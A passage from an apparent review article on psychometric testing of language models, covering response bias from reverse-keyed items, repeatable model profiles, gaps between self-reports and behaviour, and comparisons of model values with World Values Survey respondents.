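Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, 24 of which measured attitudes to risk. Some were tasks rather than questionnaires, such as choosing between gambles, where a model that always picks option B appears willing to take risks if B is always the riskier option. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 for models, well above the human figure. On instruments with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, it was about zero for models, while people remained consistent. The larger the share of reversed items, the less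 consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −0.41 for people).

### Profiles that identify the model

Shao and colleagues tested whether models' profiles are repeatable. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, covering personality, moral judgement, thinking style, social dominance and sadistic impulses. They told each model to answer as itself, and to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. They sent each item as a separate request. Each model completed the full set ten times, giving 90 sets in all.

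The models differed on 19 of the 20 dimensions scored by the questionnaires. Shao and colleagues then trained several kinds of classifier on four of the five repetitions and tested whether they could identify the models in the fifth. Using only the answers, the classifiers were right 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Classifiers trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other were up to 78 percent accurate.

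Shao and colleagues compared the models with 603,322 people who took the same 50-item Big Five inventory. The models' scores were generally higher and less spread out than people's on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and intellect (roughly, openness). The two sets of scores overlapped most on extraversion.

The narrower spread calls for some caution because nine models are a small sample and scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Missing answers may also have affected the spread. Even after up to five attempts, 13 percent of items had no valid answer. In the Big Five inventory, the share was 25 percent for extraversion items and 27 percent for emotional stability items. Shao and colleagues calculated each score from the remaining items, so two models' scores for the same trait could be based on different questions.

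### Can a repeatable profile be a repeatable bias?

Response bias alone can produce a stable and distinctive profile. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the forward-keyed items average θ + b, and the reverse-keyed items average θ − b once the scorer has flipped them. If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the final score is

(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b.

The bias cancels only if exactly half the items are reverse-keyed. In the inventory that Shao and colleagues used, only extraversion meets this condition. The table shows how two imaginary models would score if one answered 4 to every item and the other answered 2.

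| Trait | Reversed items | Always answers 4 | Always answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellect | 3 of 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Agreeableness | 4 of 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 of 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Extraversion | 5 of 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Emotional stability | 8 of 10 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The first model looks curious and anxious, and the second looks calm and incurious. Each profile would be the same on every run, and a classifier would never confuse the two, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. Meyer and colleagues found that real biases are also stable in direction and size, especially within a single inventory.

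Shao and colleagues did not analyse forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, so their results do not show how much of each profile is bias. They found that classifiers could identify the model with 67 to 78 percent accuracy using only which items it had left unanswered. A model can therefore be recognisable without any difference in personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gives another example of repeatable answers that do not carry over to a different format. The correlation between runs was at least 0.965, but the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same dimension (average correlation −0.07).

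But bias explains only part of what Shao and colleagues found. As the table shows, it pushes intellect and emotional stability scores in opposite directions, yet most of the nine models scored high on both. Most models also agreed with statements about helping everyone impartially and disagreed with statements about harming some people to help others. Both sets of statements come from one questionnaire with no reversed items, so a model that ignored their content would have answered both the same way. The similarities between the profiles must therefore reflect the content of the items.

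The differences between the models are harder to interpret. The largest were on two scales of social dominance, which measure support for some groups ranking above others. Half the items on each scale are reversed to cancel out a constant bias, but a model that gave the same answer to every item would still score 4 on these seven-point scales, far above a model that consistently rejected dominance. Kimi-K2 had the most pronounced dominance scores of the nine models, but without separate averages for its regular and reversed items, we can't tell whether it favored dominance or partly ignored the wording. Shao and colleagues have published the raw answers, so other researchers could check.

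### Social desirability

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, could explain what the profiles have in common. In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* described a similar pattern in seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

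Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items does not detect a tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model whose training rewarded calm-sounding answers will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool". Its average agreement will fall on the forward-keyed items and rise on the reverse-keyed ones, as it would if the model were low in neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also note that their analysis counts social desirability as trait variance, so it cannot be the response bias they measured.

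If all models leaned equally towards desirable answers, their averages would shift but the differences between them would not change. If some leaned further than others, several traits would rise and fall together. This may help to explain why Zierahn and colleagues found four of the five traits merging into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Suppose each trait score is the sum of a part that all four traits share and an unrelated part of its own, and that the variances of these parts are the same for every trait. The correlation between two traits is then

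shared variance / (shared variance + own variance).

For this to equal 0.92, the shared part must have 11.5 times the variance of the part specific to each trait. Models would then differ almost entirely along one line, from less to more desirable. A response bias could also create a shared part if the inventory had unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reversed items, so the merging alone does not identify the cause. Many scales might also share a dimension other than desirability. *Should we train LLMs to be human* reports that, across psychological questionnaires, models differ mainly in how far they claim inner experience.

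The studies do disagree about where models fall on the scale. Shao and colleagues' models scored on the desirable side, while Meyer and colleagues' models clustered near the midpoint once the bias was removed. The choice of models probably explains some of the difference. Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, half of them with 7.5 billion or fewer, while all nine of Shao and colleagues' models were commercial services. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, so small models that ignore the content score at the midpoint. The instructions also differed. Meyer and colleagues told models to act as a respondent and choose one of the options, whereas Shao and colleagues told them to answer as an AI under normal safety constraints.

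### More capable models

One objection to Meyer and colleagues' result is that it mainly describes weak models, and their own data give this some support. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The typical proprietary model was as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Size alone made little difference among the open models. The correlation between bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

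Meyer and colleagues argue that even the proprietary models fall outside the human range. They base this on a comparison with the average person, whose bias is smaller because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels real biases in opposite directions. If half of a group leans up by 0.3 points and half leans down by 0.3, the average person has no bias, though every individual does. Comparing the models with individual people is fairer, and by that comparison the best models are already within the human range on some traits.

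The proprietary sample is also too small to show whether its models differ more in trait or in bias. Three of its ten models are from Anthropic and three are from OpenAI, and models from the same company are unlikely to be independent. The correlation between forward and reverse averages was positive but weaker than among open models. With ten respondents, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so either trait or bias could be the larger source of variation. Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive for that reason.

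*Probable but Not Valid*, from October 2026, also suggests that the bias is now modest in typical models. On an index with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reversed items, the median general-purpose model differed from people by 0.21 human standard deviations. The specialised "decision models" in the same audit ranged from −0.27 to +3.54, and for several of them almost all the shift came from the reversed items.

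That pattern suggests that positive correlations could also arise because models misread reversed items. If a model took "I keep my cool" to mean the same as "I worry", a higher level of the trait would raise both averages, and the correlation would be positive even if the model didn't favour one end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues tested for one kind of misreading by leaving out every reversed item that contained a negation, such as "not". The correlations changed by no more than 0.08. Their test does not rule out other kinds of misreading, but misreading would not explain why five models gave the same answer to all 300 items.

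There is also some evidence that models' trait scores are related to their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in eight pairings of a trait and a task. Models with higher average neuroticism took less risk in one task (standardised coefficient 0.63), as expected if the score reflected a disposition. But openness predicted behaviour on another task in the opposite direction to what psychological theory suggests. Two other relationships were substantial but not significant, with only 11 models. When a model's scores changed between conditions, its behaviour did not change with them in any of the eight pairings.

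Meyer and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, a simple way to separate trait from bias. A researcher would keep the wording of every item but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means strong agreement on some items and strong disagreement on the others. A model that tended to pick high numbers would then give inconsistent answers, even on a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items.

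## How models differ from one another in ways people do not

Models differ from one another in response bias much more than people do. To look for other such differences, researchers give models a wide range of questions and check which answers rise and fall together from model to model. The answers mostly do not group into the traits that psychologists know from human data, as they would if models varied in the same ways as people. On questionnaires written for people, the largest difference between models seems to combine how readily a model describes itself as having an inner life with how favorably it presents itself.

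### Looking for human traits in models

Psychologists derive traits such as extraversion from correlations between people's answers. For example, people who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends wherever they go. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for all the correlations.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave 365 people in the UK and three OpenAI models a 60-item questionnaire measuring six traits, roughly the Big Five plus honesty-humility. Each model answered it about 400 times. People's answers largely grouped by trait, as expected. The answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fell into mostly arbitrary groups, and for both models one group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, where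 agreeing indicates less of the trait. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

A second questionnaire measured dark traits such as psychopathy. Among people, honesty-humility correlated at −0.57 with one psychopathy scale, as expected. Among runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation was +0.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on psychopathy.

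Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison treats runs of one model as different people, so there may have been no personality differences to find. A better test compares many different models.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, covering personality, emotion, ways of thinking, values, relationships, mental health and well-being. They sent each item in a separate request, with a prompt that did not specify who was answering. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by a main pattern in the models' answers rather than by the official scoring key. They then rescaled the scores so that every questionnaire had the same variance.

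Next they applied principal component analysis. Imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis for each questionnaire. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud of points is longest, which is the first component. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along a component, divided by the total variance, shows how much of the difference between models it carries. If every pair of the 45 questionnaires had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share would be

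(1 + 44*r*) / 45.

The first component, which Plisiecki and colleagues call the "Pinocchio dimension", explained 47.1 percent of the variance, as much as it would if every pair of questionnaires had a correlation of 0.46. The second explained 12.0 percent and the third 6.8 percent. If the questionnaires were unrelated, the first component would still explain about 8 percent by chance in a sample of 50 models. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty managing emotions all had correlations above 0.9 with the first component, ignoring the sign.

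Models from the same developer could be far apart on it, as these scores show.

| Developer | Model | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | −10.34 (lowest of the 50) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 1.42 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −7.54 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.52 |
| Cohere | Command R7B | 8.05 (highest of the 50) |

The standard deviation of these scores is the square root of 0.471 × 45, or 4.6. The two OpenAI models are therefore 2.6 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve, and the two Google models are slightly further apart. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component comes from post-training, in which developers may reward models for being agreeable and for not posing as human. But they doubt that developers aim for a particular position, because models from the same company differ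 so much.

### What the component measures

To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had the models answer all the questionnaires again as a typical human. Suppose models disagree about an item because some claim to have feelings and others deny it. The disagreement should shrink when the question is about a typical human, because a model can describe human feelings without claiming any. For each item, the researchers calculated

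variance ratio = variance between models in their ordinary answers / variance between models when answering as a typical human.

A ratio above 1 means the models disagreed more in their ordinary answers. The ratio was 13.5 for an item about picturing a remembered scene with closed eyes. But it was even higher for items about persistence (15.7) and curiosity (18.0), neither of which obviously requires inner experience.

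Disagreement fell on most kinds of item, and the typical variance dropped by 61 percent. Some of this drop is expected, because asking for a typical answer is likely to make answers more alike. But a uniform drop would leave all the ratios equal, and some items consistently stood out. When the researchers split the models into random halves and ranked the items by ratio in each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.58 on average.

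They then gave each model a second score, a weighted average of its ordinary answers. Items with higher variance ratios counted for more, and items with a ratio of 1 or less did not count. This score correlated with the first component at 0.864, which is less impressive because both scores come from the same answers. The weighted average also does not reverse-score any items, so a model that agreed with every statement would score high whether or not the statements were about experience. The correlation is therefore as consistent with a tendency to agree as with a tendency to claim inner experience.

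Seven of the ten items that correlate most negatively with the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to reward and threat. On the standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that scale, the high-scoring models were agreeing with these items too, by choosing low numbers. A general tendency to agree would produce that pattern, but a preference for high numbers would not.

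Human ratings of the items provide evidence against a purely general tendency to agree. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much the item concerns inner life and how favorably agreement would portray the respondent. The researchers compared the ratings of 289 of these items with each item's correlation with the component. Correlations tended to be more positive for items about inner life (r = 0.23) and more negative for items about observable behaviour (r = −0.23). If the component reflected only a tendency to agree, its correlations should not differ between these two kinds of item.

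Social desirability was a stronger predictor than inner life. In a regression with all six ratings, the standardized coefficients were −0.41 for desirability and +0.23 for inner life, and the other four were indistinguishable from zero. Models at the high end thus tend to accept statements about inner life and unflattering statements, such as that they are confused about their own feelings, while models at the low end tend to reject both.

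Together, the six ratings explained 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component. This figure describes differences between items, so it does not mean that inner life and desirability explain 22.1 percent of the differences between models. Noise probably accounts for some of the remainder, since models repeated their answer to an identical prompt only 70.5 percent of the time. The BIS/BAS scale may also have lowered the figure, because its items would enter the analysis with the opposite sign.

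A model's position also depends on the instructions. In a third version, the researchers asked models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience in the question. One component still dominated, explaining 41.3 percent of the variance. But when the researchers recalculated the weighted score from these answers, the new ranking of the models correlated at only 0.48 with the original.

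Plisiecki and colleagues did not give the 45 questionnaires to people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 47.1 percent. The human figure could be substantial, because people who report anxiety also tend to report depression and low well-being. The contrast with people lies more in what the component is about. People differ in how often they feel overwhelmed, but hardly any deny having feelings at all.

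### Questions written for models

Human traits may fail to appear in models because questionnaires designed for people contain the wrong questions for models. Juan Manuel Contreras explored this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He started from 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as refusing requests, hedging and agreeing with users. For each, he wrote 20 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half were worded so that agreement indicates less of the behaviour.

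The 25 models came from 17 developers and rated every statement 30 times. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 runs and kept the other 15 to check the result. A standard statistical rule suggested 19 factors, many of them small. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which replicated best and were easiest to interpret. He then kept the 100 statements that belonged clearly to one factor. The statements did not stay grouped in their original 12 categories. The largest factor, responsiveness, includes statements from 11 of them and amounts to a general description of a good assistant.

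When he repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs, the same five factors appeared, with a similarity of at least 0.957 on a scale where 1 means identical. But these runs came from the same 25 models, so they don't show that other models would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time usually changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.61.

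The factors did not match the Big Five. The largest correlation between a factor and a trait was 0.53, and no correlation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 25 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so moderate relationships remain possible.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Contreras also checked whether the models behave as they describe themselves. He collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

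| Factor | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
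| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings were noisy, so even a perfectly accurate self-description would have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. But noise cannot explain the result for guardedness, the factor on which people and model judges agreed most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the only factor with a partial match, but self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

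Self-descriptions of responsiveness matched the model judges' assessments (0.53) much better than people's. A researcher who checked a questionnaire only against other models' assessments could therefore conclude that it works when it does not.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour without raters. It used 104 real queries, some from chatbot conversations and some from people seeking advice. Each query came with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had established which replies appeal to people with particular values or traits. Researchers can use a model's probabilities for successive words to calculate the probability of a whole reply. If a model ranks benevolence high, replies that express benevolence should be relatively probable.

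Eight open models answered two questionnaires on Schwartz values and two on the Big Five. The researchers ranked the values and traits by each method and correlated the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Schwartz values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

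People's questionnaire scores did predict which of these replies they identified with, so the replies are related to the values and traits. But a reply's probability also depends on its length and phrasing. Song and colleagues found that adjusting for length did not remove the gap between the methods, but phrasing could still add noise.

Models may answer questionnaires so consistently because they recognize what the items measure. When researchers showed models an item and the definition of a trait or value, the models could usually tell whether the item measured it. They could rarely do so for replies to real queries. A model that recognizes the agreeableness items can therefore answer all of them favorably.

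To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the Big Five questionnaire, the traits explained 49 percent of the variance between item scores before the rewrite and 24 percent after it, where chance would give 9 percent. For values, the share fell from 53 to 43 percent, which could be a coincidence.

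*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that only about 24 percent of the relationships between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction expected in people, where chance would give 50 percent.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, measured 318 features of what 80 models did and wrote while working as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks such as programming and research. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six factors, which they call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

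Models differ from one another in lasting ways, but their Big Five scores barely reflect these differences. The average absolute correlation between the six factors and self-reported Big Five traits was 0.11, and unrelated scores would average about 0.1 by chance with this many models.

### Differences at the level of single words

Broad traits may also be the wrong place to look for a model's individuality. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, exciting or masculine each word is. With five repetitions of each rating, this produced 74.9 million ratings. They divided each one into

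rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + word-by-model effect + noise.

The word effect is what the models agree on about a word. The model effect is a model's tendency to rate all words higher or lower, which is a simple response bias. The word-by-model effect is what remains after subtracting both from the model's ratings, along with the overall average, and averaging out the noise. Suppose the overall average on a scale is 4, models on average rate "nurse" one point lower, and one model rates all words 0.2 points higher. That model's expected rating for "nurse" is 3.2, so if it keeps giving about 2.5, its word-by-model effect is about −0.7.

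Averaged over the 14 scales, models' disagreements about particular words (word-by-model effects) made up 16.9 percent of the variance in ratings, while the differences between words that models agreed on made up 32.1 percent. The rest came from noise and from some models giving higher or lower ratings overall. Disagreements about particular words ranged from 4.8 percent of the variance for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is.

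These deviations tended to be consistent across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff used each model's deviations on 13 scales to predict its deviations on the remaining one. A model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' deviations. The ratio does not measure how accurate the predictions were, since explaining 3 percent of the variance instead of 1 percent would also give a ratio of 3.

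The 16.9 percent may still include some response bias, because the equation removes only a constant shift. Suppose one model rates every word 25 percent further from the average than other models do. If the others rate a word 2 points above average, this model rates it 2.5 points above, and if they rate a word 2 points below, it rates it 2.5 points below. The differences of +0.5 and −0.5 depend on the word, so the equation treats them as word-by-model effects, even though both come from the model's general tendency to give more extreme ratings.

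The models' average ratings correlated with published human averages at 0.48 to 0.67. The human averages leave out differences between individual people, so they cannot show whether ten people would differ more or less than the ten models in how they rate particular words.

### Why one ratio of spreads is not enough

If models and people vary along different dimensions, which group varies more depends on the dimensions a researcher measures. Here is an invented example with two unrelated dimensions.

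| | People | Models | Models divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of sociability | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of claims to inner experience | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Total variance | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

Models vary much less than people in sociability, but ten times as much in their claims to inner experience. Adding up the variances across all the traits gives almost the same total for both groups. All three comparisons are correct, but the last is perhaps the most misleading, because it makes two very different groups look alike.

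The choice of questions also affects which group appears to vary more. Psychologists build questionnaires from statements on which people differ, and tend to leave out those that almost everyone accepts, such as "I have feelings". In building instruments for models, Contreras instead chose behaviours already known to vary between models, and Zhao and colleagues discarded features that did not distinguish them. Neither study measured people on the resulting factors.

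A fair comparison would give models and people both kinds of questions, then report the spread along each dimension and the correlations between dimensions. It would also need to measure behaviour directly, because two models may differ much more or much less in behaviour than in their questionnaire scores.

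## The values of 106 models and 95,000 people

Values are easier to compare with human data than many other dispositions, because international surveys have asked tens of thousands of people about them. Researchers have compared models with opinion polls since at least 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on the same ten Schwartz values. They conclude that models' values form tight clusters outside the human range. Their results suggest that most models' average answers differ from every country's average, but give weaker evidence that models fall outside the range of individual people or vary less than people within a country.

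### From survey answers to value scores

The human answers come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered religion, politics, economics and social life. Zhang and colleagues put 242 of its questions to 23 closed models and 83 open ones. Each question came with a short description of the respondent's situation, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy. Each of these four factors had five levels of intensity, giving 625 scenarios. With 242 questions in every scenario, each model received about 150,000 queries.

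Zhang and colleagues converted the survey answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They asked five language models which values each question reflects and followed the majority. They scored each answer from 0 to 1. On a question about the importance of friends, for example, "very important" scores 1 and "not at all important" scores 0. A person's score for a value is their average score on the questions that reflect it.

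Each person is then a point in a space with ten axes. Each country is a cloud of points, one per respondent, and each model is a cloud with one point per scenario.

### Location and spread in a single distance

To compare two clouds, Zhang and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance. Imagine each cloud as a heap of sand, and suppose that moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest average cost per grain of turning one heap into the other. If both clouds follow bell curves, the squared distance splits exactly into a part for location and a part for spread. With only one value, the formula is

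W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ (mu) is a group's average and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation. Here is an invented example.

| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The location part is 0.30², or 0.0900, and the spread part is 0.15², or 0.0225. The squared distance is their sum, 0.1125, so the distance is 0.34. Location accounts for 80 percent of the squared distance.

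With ten values, the location part is the sum of the ten squared differences between averages. The spread part is

Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

Here Σ is a group's covariance matrix, a table of how much each value varies and how the values vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the values are uncorrelated within both groups, the spread part is the sum of the ten squared differences between standard deviations. The spread part also reflects differences in the dimensions along which the groups vary, so it can be large even when their total variances are equal. For example, if one group has standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 on two values and the other has 0.1 and 0.3, their total variances are equal but the spread part is 0.08.

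### Further apart than any two countries

The two national groups of people furthest apart were separated by a distance of 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. On average, 91.9 percent of the squared distance came from location. Zhang and colleagues also compared the total variance of 21 representative models with that of each country, and 11 of the models varied less than any country.

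Models could have much narrower spreads than countries and still produce the 91.9 percent. When a model is narrower than a country, the spread part cannot exceed the country's variance, but the location part can keep growing as their averages move apart. In the one-value case, location accounts for about 92 percent if the model has half the country's standard deviation and their averages differ by 1.7 times the country's standard deviation. It also accounts for about 92 percent if the model has no spread and the averages differ by 3.4 times the country's standard deviation.

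Zhang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance from each model's average to the average of all the people. The table shows some of these distances, along with a measure of each model's dispersion on a two-dimensional map.

| Model | Distance from the human average | Dispersion on the map | Highest-ranked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 | Universalism |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 | Stimulation |
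| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | 0.147 | Stimulation |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | 0.079 | Self-direction |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.453 | Stimulation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 | Achievement |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.221 | Universalism |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 | Hedonism |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey respondents into five types to see which people the models most resemble. Most of the closed models were closest to the rarest type, the "Dynamic Challenger", which makes up 10.5 percent of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Ten of the 22 models in the full table were closest to this type, but the resemblance is only partial, since none of the ten had power among its top three values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training text and the rewards used in post-training amplify values that people describe in positive terms.

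### Different from countries or different from people

The largest distance between countries, 0.484, is easy to exceed because countries differ much less than individuals do. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between people. The average Dynamic Challenger is 0.691 from the human average, and six of the 22 models are closer to the human average than that. A model can therefore differ from every country by more than any two countries differ from each other, yet still have values that many people hold. A better test would count how many people are as far from the human average as the model is, and measure how close the model is to the nearest individuals.

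GPT-5 and many other models are much further away, so that objection does not settle the matter for them. But their distance could partly be due to response bias. If a respondent's scores on all ten values shift by the same amount *c*, the respondent moves a distance of

√(10*c*²) = 3.16*c*.

A shift of 0.153 in all ten scores, or about 0.6 of a point on a five-point question, is therefore enough to produce a distance of 0.484. A real bias would not shift the scores equally, since agreement counts towards a value on some questions and against it on others, but the example shows that a small bias can produce a distance larger than the gap between countries.

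Subtracting each respondent's own average would remove a shift that affects all their answers equally, but the scoring formula omits this step. The omission may also have affected the human types. The "Quiet Conformist" type accounts for 24.4 percent of people and scores low on all ten values, even though some of those values oppose one another. Some of these people may be using the scale differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance of 1.505 is suspicious for a similar reason. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a distance that large requires a typical difference of 0.48 on each value, almost half the scale.

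The matching of questions to values is another weak point. All five models that sorted the questions matched the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's theory would suggest benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to. The models' agreement doesn't show that the match is right, because they may all have made the same mistake.

Errors like this could have a large effect on stimulation, the highest-ranked value for 11 of the 22 models. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the values of two small models, and every change in the stimulation score was a multiple of 0.125. A score would change in steps of that size if it averaged only two five-option questions. If the main comparison also used so few questions about stimulation, they would count as much towards the distance as dozens of questions about another value.

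The scenarios could also have shifted the models' averages. Zhang and colleagues found that scores for achievement, hedonism and stimulation fell when the models had to imagine being under high pressure. The human respondents answered without a scenario, so a fairer comparison of averages would use only the answers that the models gave without one.

### What a model's spread consists of

The study measures how much answers vary between people in a country, but for a model it measures how much they vary between imagined scenarios. A narrow cloud therefore means that a model's answers change little from one scenario to another. The closest human equivalent would be one person answering the survey in 625 imagined scenarios, and that person would probably also vary less than a whole country.

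The scoring formula can also hide variation within a scenario, because it averages the scores of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If half of a country's people scored 0 on a question and half scored 1, a model that gave each answer a probability of 0.5 in every scenario would match the country perfectly. But its average score would always be 0.5, so it would appear to have no spread. The size of this effect depends on the model, because some providers do not reveal answer probabilities, and a single sampled answer would retain some of this variation.

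In Zhang and colleagues' study, power, stimulation and hedonism changed most from one scenario to another, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Social norms had a significant effect on eight of the ten values, and rank in a hierarchy had one on six. When models reasoned before answering, their overall sensitivity to the scenarios fell by about 12 percent, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13 percent.

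The dispersion figures in the table and the statement that closed models lie entirely beyond the human boundary are based on two-dimensional maps, which Zhang and colleagues drew with a method called UMAP. UMAP is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the original space, but it may stretch or shrink other distances. A cluster that looks small or isolated on such a map may therefore not be so in the original ten dimensions. The comparison of 11 models with countries uses all ten dimensions, so this problem does not affect it.

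Distances on the map are hard to interpret. GPT-2 and GPT-5.2 are both 4.8 units from the human average, while GPT-5 is 3.9 units away. GPT-2, a base model from 2019, was not trained to answer questions, so a large distance may reflect an inability to answer the survey as well as unusual values.

The two Claude models are the clearest exceptions to the tight clusters. Their dispersions (0.453 and 0.480) are more than twice that of any other model in the table and more than three times the average of the other ten closed models (0.129). They are also closer to the human average than any other closed model except Doubao. Each model's cloud is made up of scenarios, so the Claude models seem to adapt their answers to the situation more than the other models do. This fits Nguyen and Ahmad's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers on every run but different answers when the instructions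 changed.

The published averages seem to leave out one of these exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report an average dispersion of 0.159 for the closed models, but the twelve figures in their table average 0.186 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.159 without it. Leaving it out would also explain why they refer to 21 models while their table lists 22. The ten open models, most of them small, have an average dispersion of only 0.110, although Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models have less dispersed values.

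### Preferences that converge as models grow

A survey respondent can rate every value highly, but choices between outcomes show which values the respondent would give up. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offered such choices to 23 models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. For each question, the model saw two outcomes, labelled A and B, and was told to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times at temperature 1.

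They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model favors it. In their equation, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

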